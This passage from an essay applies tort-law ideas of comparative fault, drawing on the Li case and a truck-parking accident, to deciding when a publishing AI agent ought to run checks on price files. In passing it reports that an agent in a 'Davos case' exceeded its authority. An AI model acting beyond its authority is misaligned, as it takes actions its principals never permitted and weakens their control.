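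The standard also suits the Davos case better than the case of a bad price file. Heyneman's agent exceeded its authority, but a publishing agent can publish someone else's mistake while acting within its authority. The requirement to show where information came from might help by prompting the agent to notice that nothing supports a $6 price for a television.

### Why a share of fault is a poor guide beforehand

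A court divides the fault after an accident, partly to compensate the victim and partly to discourage carelessness, but an agent must act before anyone knows whether there will be an accident. The eventual percentages also depend on what the other side did. If a sudden, unpreventable brake failure had sent Cabral off the road, he might have borne none of the fault and Ralphs much more of it, even though Horn would have parked the same way. A publishing agent deciding whether to check a file doesn't know whether the pricing team has been slightly careless, very careless or just unlucky.

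The percentages are also rough. In *Li*, the California judges admitted that assigning a percentage to each party's negligence can be difficult, especially with several parties, and that jurors may be tempted to average their guesses. Nobody could reliably predict whether a jury would assign the publishing company 5% or 15% of the fault.

That difference could decide whether the check is worth the company's money. Suppose a court would put 5% of the loss on the company if it skipped the check and nothing if it ran it. With an expected loss of $25 per unchecked file, skipping the check would cost the company $1.25 per file in damages, less than the $1.50 the check costs. An agent that tried only to minimise its company's own costs would therefore skip the check. But the check is plainly worth running, because it prevents $20 of expected loss per file, most of which would fall on the shop.

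Lawsuits also give a one-sided picture of precautions, because judges seldom see the false alarms. A bad file that costs $5,000 might lead to a claim, but a good file that the agent held for an hour almost never would. Judges do sometimes say that a precaution would have been excessive, but they say it about precautions that someone failed to take before an accident.

The facts behind a verdict are more useful to an agent than the percentage of fault it assigns. Horn had safer places to stop nearby and no urgent reason to stop where he did, and his employer had told its drivers not to stop there. The people who configure a publishing agent can ask similar questions in advance, such as whether a check is easy to run and whether anything urgent depends on skipping it. They don't have to guess what share of the loss a jury would assign them.
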